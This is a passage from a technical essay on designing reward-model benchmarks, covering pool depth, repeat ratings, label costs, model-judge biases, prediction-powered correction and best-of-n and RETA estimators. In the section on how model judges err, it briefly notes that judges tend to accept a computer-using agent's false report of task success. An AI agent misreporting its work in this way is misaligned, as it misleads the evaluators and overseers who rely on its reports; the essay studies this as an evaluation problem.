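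This result is compatible with the table above, because the variance formula shows how precisely a benchmark measures a score, while the experiment tested whether the score predicts something else. A benchmark with 6,400 shallow pools could measure accuracy very precisely and still miss the errors that matter under strong selection. Wen and colleagues also found that, for reinforcement learning, the most predictive pairs had a preferred response near the top of the oracle's ranking, and small pools contain few such responses. However, the oracle in these experiments was a reward model with no random noise, and it shared its base model with every candidate. The advantage of deep pools might be smaller with noisy human labels.

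A builder who needs both precision and depth can split the budget between a shallow part and a deep part. For example, the shallow part could have 640 prompts with 20 responses each, and the deep part 50 prompts with 256 responses each, so that each part uses 12,800 labels. Under the assumptions in the table, the standard error is 0.041 on the shallow part and 0.079 on the deep part. The shallow part can separate fairly close candidates, and the deep part can reveal a large failure at n = 64. This split seems a better default than 256 responses to every prompt.

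### Rating the same response more than once

Much of the evidence on repeat ratings comes from tests of systems other than reward models. In these studies, an "item" is whatever the raters judge, such as a translation or a comment.

For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. The data cover 181 documents, with 15 systems translating into German and 13 into Chinese, and three people rated each translation. They repeatedly drew subsets of the ratings to simulate smaller studies, then counted how often a second study ranked systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

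For a simple mean with independent noise, a fixed number of ratings gives a lower variance when each document is rated once than when half as many documents are rated twice. If σ_d² is the variance between documents and σ_r² the variance between ratings, n ratings give a variance of (σ_d² + σ_r²)/n with single rating and (2σ_d² + σ_r²)/n with double rating. Single rating is therefore better whether raters or documents cause more noise, although Riley and colleagues say the choice depends on which does. Their study compared only one rating with two, and its raters were experts. It cites older work with crowd workers in which a reliable score for one translation took 15 or more ratings, but a builder comparing candidates over many prompts doesn't need a reliable score for each response.

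In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They simulated ratings that resembled seven existing datasets, including one of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They then compared a simulated model that matched the human ratings with one they had deliberately distorted. With the total number of ratings fixed, the significance test often detected the distortion more easily as ratings per item increased, even up to 100. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 ratings per item to detect the difference in mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating and the human mean. More items with fewer ratings each worked better for "Wins", the share of items on which one model comes closer to the human mean than the other.

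The choice of score explains much of the disagreement. Suppose one model predicts the true mean rating exactly, another is always half a point off, and single human ratings have a standard deviation of 2. With one rating per item, the models' expected absolute errors against the human mean are 1.60 and 1.65, so the true gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.05. With 16 ratings per item, the gap is 0.18. Adding items would measure the 0.05 gap more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.5.

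RETA and best-of-n don't shrink differences in this way. The candidate's scores determine which responses count, and the oracle's ratings of those responses are averaged over many prompts, so random errors cancel. Repeat ratings matter if the oracle's ratings decide which responses count as the best. The top-rated response out of 256 is likely to be one that the oracle overrated by chance, so single ratings would exaggerate how good the best possible selection is.

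Ranking accuracy lies between these cases. If the oracle reverses a fraction p of the labels at random, the accuracy gap between two candidates shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p. At p = 0.2, a true gap of 5 percentage points becomes 3. Taking the majority of three labels cuts the error rate to about 10%, and the gap becomes 4 points. But collecting three labels per pair leaves a third as many pairs, which raises the standard error by 73%, while the gap grows by only 32%. For independent pairs, this calculation favours single labels at every error rate below one half. Measuring the candidates' true accuracy, rather than just ranking them, still requires cleaner labels or an estimate of p.

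Homan and colleagues increased the number of outputs from each model together with the number of human ratings, so part of the improvement came from measuring the models better. A builder of a reward-model benchmark wouldn't get that part, because a reward model that outputs a number normally gives the same response the same score each time.

They also treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, one person rates many items, and their personal tastes affect all of those ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave each rating. They used the toxicity comments, which the same five people had rated in batches of 20, and DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. The table gives the smallest budget at which a test detected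 the worse of two simulated models, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

| Data and score | Ignoring who rated | Tracking raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500; 1 per item | 2,500; 1 per item |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500; 9 per item | 1,000; 20 per item |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000; 40 per item | 5,000; 40 per item |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000; 40 per item | 1,000; 100 per item |

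Pandita and colleagues tested only a few budget sizes, so the fivefold increase in the first row is approximate. The toxicity data have only five ratings per comment, so the simulation reused them to reach 20. Even so, the main result follows from shared tastes. Raters who favour long answers will favour, on every prompt, a candidate that does the same. This adds a term σ_v²/m to the variance, where σ_v measures how much the raters' tastes change the comparison and m is the number of different raters. With σ_v = 0.1 and five raters, this term alone gives a standard error of 0.045, more than the total standard error of the 800 × 32 design.

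The remedy is to employ more raters, which doesn't require more ratings per response. Riley and colleagues recommend giving raters equal shares of the work and having the same person rate every system's output for a given input. In their German data, this grouping roughly doubled the stability of the ranking compared with random assignment. In a reward-model benchmark, one rater would rate all the responses to a prompt, so that the rater's general strictness cancels when the responses are compared. One person can reasonably rate 8 or 16 responses to a prompt, but probably not 256.

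Repeats also make sense when they are much cheaper than first ratings. If each response costs c_y to prepare and read, and each rating then costs c_r, the best number of ratings is

R = (σ_e/σ_w) × √(c_y/c_r)

Suppose rating noise makes up 4 of the 16 units of within-prompt variance in the example. If reading a response costs the same as another rating, R is about 0.6, so one rating is enough. If reading costs 100 times as much, R is about 6. Reading made up nearly all the cost for Chen and colleagues, who got ten scores from GPT-4 in a single query, because each score was only one token long. Repeating ratings reduces the random variation in a model judge's scores but not their bias.

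### Setting the numbers

The best split depends on variances that differ between benchmarks, so the builder should measure them in a pilot. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) similarly reports that when prompts are sorted by how often a language model solves them, the number of responses needed for a stable result changes with the model, the dataset and the cut-off. Sampling noise also affects PPE's filter. With 32 responses, a prompt with a true success rate of 15% would fall below the 10% cut-off 27% of the time.

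1. **Choose the score and the strongest selection to test.** If the benchmark must cover best-of-8, pools of 32 are about right. If it only needs ranking accuracy, pools of four may be enough.

2. **Run the pilot.** A reasonable size is 50 prompts with 32 responses each and two ratings per response, or 3,200 ratings. The builder scores the responses with several existing reward models that resemble the expected candidates. If the prompts come in related groups, such as translations of one question, the pilot should include whole groups. The ratings can go into the final benchmark if the builder drew the prompts at random and doesn't discard any because of their results.

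3. **Estimate the components.** For rating noise, compute each prompt's difference once from the first ratings and once from the second. Half the mean squared gap between the two, multiplied by N, estimates σ_e². For the within-prompt part, split each pool at random into halves and compute the difference in each half. Half the mean squared gap, multiplied by N/2, estimates σ_w² + σ_e²/R. For the between-prompt part, take the variance of the full-pool differences across prompts and subtract (σ_w² + σ_e²/R)/N. With more than two reward models, the builder can repeat this for each pair or fit them all together with the mixed-effects model in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026).

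4. **Set the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and solve for k.** For 80% power at the 5% level, adapting Miller's formula gives

   k = 7.85 × (σ_u² + σ_w²/N + σ_e²/(NR))/δ²

5. **Compare the designs that fit the budget.** Under the assumptions used above, detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes 3,336 prompts with 4 responses each (13,344 ratings), 589 prompts with 32 (18,848) or 246 prompts with 256 (62,976). The builder then chooses the deepest pool that the budget allows and sets R to 1 unless repeats are very cheap or the score depends on exact ratings of single responses.

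A pilot of this size gives only rough estimates. If the assumed values were true, its estimate of σ_u² would typically be 0.25 ± 0.16. Across that range, the expected standard error for the 800 × 32 design varies only from 0.027 to 0.034, because variation within prompts contributes more to it than variation between prompts. For the 100 × 256 design, it varies from 0.039 to 0.069, so a builder considering very deep pools needs a larger pilot.

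The calculation may also show that the budget is too small to detect the difference the builder cares about. With these variances, no division of 25,600 ratings can reliably detect a difference of 0.05 points, because within-prompt variation alone limits the smallest detectable difference to 0.07. Detecting 0.05 would take about 53,000 ratings, even with four responses per prompt. The builder would have to buy that many or report candidates that close as tied.

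## Choosing human, model-judge or automatically checked labels

The number of labels a budget buys depends mostly on their source. Human labels can cost hundreds of times as much as labels from model judges, and each source tends to produce different errors. Random errors make a benchmark's results noisier, but systematic errors do more harm because the stored labels are reused and bias the results of every reward model tested later.

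### What each kind of label costs

For *OSReward*, three annotators independently checked every screenshot and action in each run of a computer-using agent, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. Labelling the 1,019 runs and rechecking the hardest ones took about 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run. Short items take much less time. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, describes experts who supplied 100 labels for a search system in two hours, or 72 seconds each. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a label would cost about $24 for *OSReward* and 60 cents for the search system.

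Model judges cost cents or less per judgment. *JudgeLM* (2023) spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments from GPT-4. *OSReward* used 27 models to judge its human-labelled runs, at prices from around May 2026, and also trained its own small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B.

| Source of the labels | Total | Per label |
|---|---|---|
| *OSReward*, three annotators and review | 800 hours for 1,019 runs | 47 minutes |
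| Divekar, search experts | 2 hours for 100 labels | 72 seconds |
| *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8 | about $100 for 1,019 runs | 10 cents |
| *OSReward*, GPT-5.5 | $45 for 1,019 runs | 4 cents |
| *OSReward*, OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 for 1,019 runs | 0.13 cents |
| *JudgeLM*, GPT-4 in 2023 | about $4,000 for 100,000 | 4 cents |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 ratings | $199.30 for 25,600 | 0.8 cents |

An automatic check costs almost nothing per response once someone has written it, but it works only where a program can detect success. For computer-using agents, each task needs its own program, which usually has to inspect the machine the agent worked on and so can't label recordings of old runs. Checks can also pass responses that a human would fail. *OSReward*'s annotators failed any agent that gave a correct answer without obtaining or verifying it on the machine, whereas a program that compares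 only the final answer would pass it. In a pilot study, the best judges disagreed with existing checking programs on about a quarter of desktop verdicts. Both the judges and the programs make mistakes, so that figure isn't the error rate of either.

Human labels have limits too. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, warns that another group of experts would give different numbers and that the organisers gradually lose access to the original group. If the labels are stored, losing access matters only when the builder wants to add responses. This is a good reason to buy the human labels in one campaign.

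### How model judges err

On the full *OSReward* set, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human verdict 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard runs, most of which annotators had disagreed on, it agreed 69.7% of the time, about what a judge would score by marking every run as a failure. The average judge scored 52% on these runs.

Two thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks accepted as successes, and this was the most common error for every judge. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5–7%, and rerunning the same judge on the same input with some randomness changes 6–9%, so the choice of screenshots hardly mattered. A judge is therefore likely to accept an agent's false report of success.

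Adding judges helped little because they failed on the same runs. A majority vote of three top judges beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs, but voting doesn't reveal which one.

The team therefore built its training data only from runs on which strong judges agreed, keeping about 85%. It notes that an evaluation can't discard cases like this. *Aligning Agents via Planning* did discard them. It had three model judges score each sequence of an agent's actions, dropped cases that stayed ambiguous after a further review, and then dropped pairs on which another judge reversed the verdict. This filtering removes much of the random noise, but it also removes many of the hard comparisons and keeps any pair on which all the judges are wrong. Two people also labelled 291 pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured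 by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the type of task. These figures don't measure how often the model judges were right.

On ordinary text, the direction of the bias depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on MT-Bench and found that three favoured longer answers, Claude favoured concise ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, far above position bias (the effect of answer order), which never exceeded 0.04. Better prompting and similar remedies gave significant improvements of 4.5 to 11.5 percentage points in five combinations of judge and method.

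A builder can't detect a model judge's bias from its verdicts alone. If polished answers win, the judge may be rewarding polish, or those answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data cannot distinguish these explanations. The builder needs either some trusted labels or a design that presents the same content in different ways.

### Random errors and shared errors

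Random label errors shrink accuracy gaps, as the previous section showed, and they also lower the scores themselves. If an oracle mislabels a fraction e of pairs at random, a candidate that is right on a share b of the pairs will score

b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e

because it agrees with the oracle when both are right and when both are wrong. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs needed to detect the gap between the 80% and 90% candidates, relative to perfect labels.

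| Wrong labels | Perfect candidate | 90% candidate | 80% candidate | Gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 1 |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 9 points | 1.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 8 points | 1.6 |
| 20% | 80% | 74% | 68% | 6 points | 2.8 |
| 30% | 70% | 66% | 62% | 4 points | 6.3 |

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward model can't score above 1 − e, but the ranking of the models doesn't change, and more pairs make up for the lost precision. Accuracy topped out at 60–70% on the old test sets, which is consistent with error rates of 30–40% if the errors were random.

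Errors shared by the oracle and a candidate can change how candidates rank. Suppose the oracle mislabels 10% of pairs and a candidate is truly right on 80%. If the candidate's mistakes are unrelated to the oracle's, it scores 74%. If it is wrong on every pair the oracle gets wrong, it scores 90%, and if it is right on all of those pairs, it scores 70%. Three equally accurate candidates can therefore score up to 20 points apart, and collecting more pairs would measure this gap more precisely but not remove it.

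The order can even reverse completely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*) prove this for a judge that answers questions with two possible answers, and a group of models that get right everything the judge gets right, plus some of what it gets wrong. The best of these models comes last when scored against the judge's answers, because each improvement on the judge counts as an error. Choosing the better of two responses also has two possible answers, so the result applies directly to reward models. A copy of the judge would score 100%, while a perfect candidate would score no more than the judge's own accuracy.

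Suppose the judge rates responses and gives long ones an extra point. If half of P's selections are long and 80% of Q's are, Q's average rating rises by 0.3 points more than P's, even if Q is no better. The 800 × 32 design in the previous section could detect a true difference of 0.09, so it would show this false lead with high confidence.

With fresh labels, a builder who discovers such a bias can change the judge before the next comparison. If the labels are stored, every later candidate that shares the bias scores higher for it, and developers who choose reward models by their scores will tend to keep those candidates. Reward models trained on a judge's verdicts, such as OS-Shepherd, which was trained on those of strong judges, would also score too high on a benchmark labelled by the same judge. One warning sign is a candidate that scores clearly above the ceiling in the table, since it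 can only do this by reproducing some of the oracle's mistakes.

### Correcting a judge with a random human sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines cheap and trusted labels. The judge labels every response, people label a random part, and the difference between them on that part corrects the judge's average. If J is the judge's rating and H the human one,

estimate = mean of J over all responses + mean of (H − J) over the human-labelled responses

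Suppose a judge rates 1,000 responses at 7.4 on average. People label 100 of them and give a mean of 6.8, while the judge's mean for the same 100 is 7.3. The judge rated these responses 0.5 too high on average, so subtracting 0.5 from 7.4 gives an estimate of 6.9 for the full set. This is slightly above the human mean of 6.8 because the judge's ratings suggest that the 100 responses were slightly worse than the rest.

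The correction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its cause, because people labelled a random sample. It also adds noise, and with a poor judge the result can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies J by a weight λ in both places. Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the formula above. If ρ is the correlation between H and J and judge labels are unlimited, the best weight reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its value with human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels, which is 1.3 times as many at ρ = 0.5, about 2 at 0.7 and 5.3 at 0.9.

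A model judge can be useful for some prompts even when its overall correlation with human labels is low. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) construct a case where predictions are informative in one region and misleading in another, so the two effects cancel and PPI++ gains nothing. They propose using the predictions only where they help. A benchmark builder can get some of this benefit by weighting the judge's predictions separately for each type of prompt.

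Divekar applied PPI to the share of a search engine's first four results that are relevant, a measure much like one that scores a reward model's top picks. With 30 human annotations alone, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 49 human annotations alone would have given. Those judgments cost $946, but judging 3,000 queries would have reduced the error nearly as much for about $47 at the same rate. Claude 3 Haiku, a cheaper model, reduced the standard error to 3.86 for $79.

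### Applying the correction to stored labels

With a reward-model benchmark, the builder doesn't know which responses future candidates will select. The remedy is to choose a random fraction π of the whole pool for human labelling before testing any candidate. A later candidate's score is then

score = mean over its picks of [J + A(H − J)/π]

where A is 1 if the response has a human label and 0 otherwise. Every response had the same chance π of getting a human label, whichever candidate might later pick it. On average A/π equals 1, so J cancels and the human rating remains.

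For example, let π be 0.2 and suppose a candidate picks ten responses that the judge rates at 8 on average. Two of them have human labels, which are 1 and 2 points below the judge's. Dividing the differences, −1 and −2, by 0.2 gives −5 and −10. The other eight responses count as zero, so the mean over all ten is −1.5. Adding this to 8 gives a corrected score of 6.5.

The correction's precision depends on the number of picks. Suppose there are 100 prompts with 256 responses each, and humans label a fraction π = 0.1 of the responses, or 2,560 in total. If the judge scores responses half a point too high on average, and the gap between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 1, the correction adds a standard error of √(9 × 1.25/M), where M is the effective number of picks.

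| Score | Effective picks | With human labels | Added standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256 | 100 | about 10 | 0.34 |
| Best-of-16 | 3,100 | about 310 | 0.06 |
| Top quarter | 6,400 | about 640 | 0.04 |

The correction easily removes a half-point bias for the top quarter, but for best-of-256 its uncertainty is nearly as large as the bias.

Two changes help. The first is to subtract the judge's average bias over the whole pool from every J before applying the formula. The 2,560 human labels estimate this average well, and after the subtraction, the correction on the picks only has to cover the difference between the judge's bias on them and its average bias.

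The second is to give responses that candidates are likely to pick a higher chance of human labelling, and divide each correction by that response's chance of being labelled. For instance, the builder could label each of the 16 responses per prompt that existing reward models rank highest with a probability of 0.8, and each of the other 240 with a probability of 0.053, which keeps the total at 2,560. If 90% of a candidate's top picks are among the 16, the added standard error for best-of-256 drops from 0.34 to 0.16. For an unusual candidate whose top picks are all among the other 240, it rises to 0.47. I think the gain is worth that risk as long as the builder reports each candidate's own standard error. No response should have a zero chance of human labelling, because an error in its label could then never be corrected.

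The same method works for ranking accuracy, with H and J recording whether the candidate agrees with the human and judge verdicts on a pair, respectively. If people rate responses separately, the probability that both responses in a pair have human ratings is only about π², so the formula must divide by π².

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how far any such correction can reduce the need for human labels. Let b be the share of a model's answers that are truly right, and a the share on which the judge's verdict is correct. Their theorem says that if

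0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5. An unbiased method can therefore save at most half of the human labels, however many judge labels it uses. The result assumes right-or-wrong labels, human labels on a uniformly random sample, and a method that doesn't model how errors depend on the prompt.

A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches all 10 wrong answers. Its 10 mistakes are then correct answers that it rejects, so half of its 20 rejections are wrong. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, which makes each human label as informative as 1.8 human labels without the judge. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 2/ε.

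In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when strong judges assessed much weaker models. A judge that gave probabilities instead of verdicts did slightly better. Dorner and colleagues didn't test reward models, so whether the limit applies to them has to be worked out for each kind of score.

The result applies exactly to ranking accuracy. Each pair is a yes-or-no question, a is the judge's accuracy on the pairs, and b is the candidate's accuracy on them. The table gives the theoretical limit, followed by the factor if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the candidate's.

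| Judge's accuracy | Candidate right on 70% | Candidate right on 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | limit 3, factor 1.5 | limit 2, factor 1.2 |
| 90% | limit 6, factor 2.5 | limit 2, factor 1.6 |
| 95% | limit 12, factor 4.6 | limit 4, factor 2.5 |

The savings shrink as candidates improve, so a builder who wants the benchmark to last should plan for the right-hand column. Dorner and colleagues note that savings could be larger where judging is easier than the task. But a reward model's task is already judging, so the judge needs some other advantage, such as a reference answer the candidate doesn't see.

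The limit doesn't apply to a comparison of two close candidates. Only the pairs on which they disagree matter, and each candidate is right on about half of those. Any judge that does better than chance on these pairs is more accurate than the candidates, so the theorem's condition fails. If the judge is right on a share r of the disputed pairs, ρ is 2r − 1, and the factor exceeds 2 once r passes 85%. But disputed pairs are usually hard, and at 70%, the accuracy of the best judge on *OSReward*'s hard runs, the factor is only 1.2.

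For selection scores based on success or failure, b is the success rate of the candidate's picks. The judges' error rates in *OSReward* allow a rough test if we use the success rates of its two sets (43% and 30%) in place of b.

| Judge | Factor on the full set | Factor on the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 2.1 | 1.05 |

These factors exceed 2 on the full set because the agents fail often. If a strong candidate's picks succeeded 95% of the time, the theorem would apply again, and Claude Opus 4.8, with its full-set error rates, would give a factor of about 1.4. The theorem doesn't cover human ratings on a ten-point scale, but 1/(1 − ρ²) still gives the saving from PPI++.

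### Few human labels and borrowed error rates

When only ten picks have human labels, it is tempting to correct the score with error rates measured elsewhere. The classical Rogan–Gladen method does this for right-or-wrong labels. If the judge accepts a share q₁ of the right responses and rejects a share q₀ of the wrong ones, then

true share = (judged share + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimating q₀ and q₁ once from all the human labels in the pool, and using them for every candidate, can give badly wrong results when the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared.

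Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right responses and 20% of wrong ones across the pool. Candidates P and Q both pick right responses 80% of the time, but Q's wrong picks are polished and the judge accepts 60% of them. The judge then accepts 80% of P's picks and 88% of Q's. Correcting both with the pool's rates gives 80% and 91%, so the correction increases Q's false lead from 8 points to 11. This happens because the correction divides the gap by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.75 here and gets smaller as the judge gets worse.

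Fiedler found real cases of this with two language models answering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In biology, the denominator for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Correcting each candidate's score with human labels on its own picks avoids this problem but increases variance.

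*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within intervals computed from the human-labelled sample. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A version that sorts items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. For stored labels, the intervals should come from the candidate's own picks, because intervals from the whole pool would bring back part of the problem that Fiedler describes.

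Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when judge and humans agreed almost perfectly, probably because even a small constant bias looks significant when the judge's scores have little random noise.

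Arawjo's software reports no results with fewer than 15 human labels, a cut-off based loosely on simulations. The best-of-256 score above has about ten, so it would fall short. Raising π to 0.22 would give at least 15 labelled picks more than 95% of the time. Arawjo also suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor when it is below 0.2. For samples under 100, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data. Fiedler uses the bootstrap throughout, so a builder with few prompts should check by simulation that the intervals cover the true value at the stated rate.

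### Setting the human share

If a human label costs c_H and a judge label c_J, the share of responses that gives the most precise average for the money is

π = √[((1 − ρ²)/ρ²) × (c_J/c_H)]

This follows from minimising the variance of PPI++ at a fixed total cost, assuming the responses themselves are free. With human labels at 60 cents, judge labels at 0.8 cents and ρ² = 0.5, π is about 0.11. Human labels for an entire pool of 25,600 responses would cost $15,360. Judge labels for the whole pool plus human labels for a tenth of it would cost about $1,740. The resulting average would be as precise as one from about 4,650 human labels, which would cost $2,790.

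When human labels are as expensive as *OSReward*'s, paying for a strong judge makes sense. At $24 per human label and the full-set error rates, the formula puts the share of runs needing human labels at about 5% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Reaching a given precision costs about a tenth less in total than with OS-Shepherd-9B, even though each Opus verdict costs over 70 times as much. The formula applies to averages over many picks. A builder who cares most about best-of-256 needs human labels on a larger share of runs, or on the runs most likely to be picked.

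## Scoring a new reward model from the stored labels

The builder can score a new candidate from the stored ratings in four steps.

1. The candidate scores every stored response.
2. For each prompt, the builder sorts the responses by the candidate's score, lowest first.
3. The builder multiplies each response's stored rating by a weight that depends on its place in this order, then adds up the results. This gives one number per prompt.
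4. The builder averages these numbers over the prompts, using the same prompt weights for every candidate.

Best-of-n and RETA differ mainly in the weights in step 3. Best-of-n puts most of the weight on the top few responses, while RETA gives equal weight to every response in a top fraction.

### Best-of-n from every subset

A builder could estimate the quality of best-of-3 by averaging, over all possible draws of three responses from the pool, the oracle's rating of the response the candidate scores highest. Counting the draws in which each response scores highest gives this average exactly, without simulation.

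A pool of N responses contains C(N, n) subsets of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The response ranked i-th from the bottom wins a subset if it belongs to the subset and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are i − 1 responses below it, so it wins C(i − 1, n − 1) subsets. Its weight is therefore

w_i = C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n)

Suppose N = 5 and n = 3, so there are 10 subsets.

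| Candidate's ranking, from the bottom | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's rating | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Subsets won | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Weight | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate is 0.1 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.1, compared with a mean of 6 for the whole pool. It is unbiased because the responses in the pool were drawn independently from the reference policy, so any three of them have the same joint distribution as three new ones.

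Nakano and colleagues introduced this estimator for WebGPT. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applies it to 64 stored answers to questions about images, with GPT-4o as the oracle. The appendix by Chen and colleagues misprints the denominator as C(n, n), which always equals 1 and would turn 7.1 into 71. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the correct formula.

The binomials become enormous for large pools, but a program can avoid computing them. The top response has weight n/N, and multiplying w_i by (i − n)/(i − 1) gives the weight of the response just below it. In the example, the weights are 0.6, 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.3, and 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1.

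The same five ratings give a curve of 6, 6.8, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.0 for n from 1 to 5. It drops at the end only because the candidate's favourite is rated 7 and its second choice is rated 8. A drop on one prompt is not evidence that the candidate gets worse under stronger selection.

Ties need care. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, average the weights within each tied group, because ordinary sorting breaks ties by file order. With the lowest scores first, the tied response that comes last in the file would get the largest weight. If the file lists good responses first or last, a candidate that gives many equal scores will look better or worse than it is. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, count the subsets won by identical responses, and the same count works for tied scores. If L responses score below the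 tied group and E score at or below it, the group's total weight is

[C(E, n) − C(L, n)]/C(N, n)

If the top two responses in the example tied, they would share a weight of 0.9 and the estimate would be 7.25. Sorting alone would give 7.1 or 7.4, depending on the file order. Some ties come only from rounding, so the builder should store the candidate's scores at full precision. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), which also computes its curve exactly, shows that ties can only lower the expected rank of the selected response.

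Some generative reward models give a different score each time they run. The builder should score each response as many times as the developer would in use, because averaging more scores produces a different selector, which can be worse. Shah and Li give an example with two responses whose true values are 0 and 0.5, where each score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Selecting on one score per response gives an expected value of 0.375, and selecting on the average of two gives 0.344.

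### Best-of-n when few responses have labels

Schweisthal and colleagues estimate best-of-n with only one labelled response per prompt. They draw a pool of unlabelled responses to find where the labelled one falls in the candidate's ranking. A response that outscores a share u of the pool is about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be the best-of-n pick as to be a random draw. For n = 8, this ratio is 3.8 at the 90th percentile and 0.06 at the median.

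The method first applies the subset formula to cheap predicted ratings, such as a model judge's. For each labelled response, it then subtracts the predicted rating from the true one and multiplies the difference by n·uⁿ⁻¹. It adds the average of these weighted differences to the first result. This corrects the predictions much as PPI does and lets a builder spread labels over many prompts while still testing fairly strong selection.

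The corrected estimates are less precise at large n. In a simulation, their 95% interval was nearly nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8. The uncorrected predictions gave very narrow intervals that never contained the true value.

### How RETA works

Chen and colleagues designed RETA, short for "reliability at η", to depend on more than one response per prompt. For each prompt, RETA(1/4) averages the oracle ratings of the quarter of responses that the candidate scores highest, then divides by the average rating of all the responses. The final score is the average of these ratios over prompts. Random selection would give 1 on average. In the example, the top two of five responses have ratings of 8 and 7, so the simple version of RETA at η = 0.4 is 7.5/6 = 1.25, meaning the selected responses are rated 25% above average.

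The formal definition refers to an unlimited supply of responses. Chen and colleagues prove that, as the pool grows, the score approaches

RETA(η) = mean over prompts of E[J(a) | Y(a) ≥ Θ(η)] / E[J(a)]

where J(a) is the oracle's rating of response a, Y(a) is the candidate's score, and Θ(η) is the score that a fraction η of responses reach. In words, the average rating of the top quarter settles at the average rating of all possible responses above a fixed cut-off. The proof works because the cut-off in a large sample approaches the true one. It requires that the ratings have upper and lower limits and that the cut-off doesn't jump at the chosen η.

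A real pool is finite, so Chen and colleagues estimate the limit by resampling. For each prompt, they draw 200 random sets of n responses, average the ratings of the top ηn in each set, and take the mean across sets. They repeat this for every n from 3N^(2/3) to 5N^(2/3), which is about 121 to 202 when N = 256, and average the results. When ηn isn't a whole number, they interpolate. For n = 121 and η = 1/4, ηn is 30.25, so they use the top 30 responses plus a blend of the 30th and 31st, which gets a weight of one quarter.

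They reason that a small n puts the cut-off in slightly the wrong place, while an n close to N leaves almost nothing to average over. They took the exponent 2/3 from results on resampling quantiles and chose the constants 3 and 5 by trial and error.

Resampling seems unnecessary when the top fraction is a quarter of 256 responses. It gives partial weight to responses ranked near 64th and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. Over 100 prompts, this would typically move the score by a few hundredths of a percentage point compared with averaging the top 64. Resampling makes more difference when η is so small that the top fraction contains only a few responses.

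### What the normaliser does

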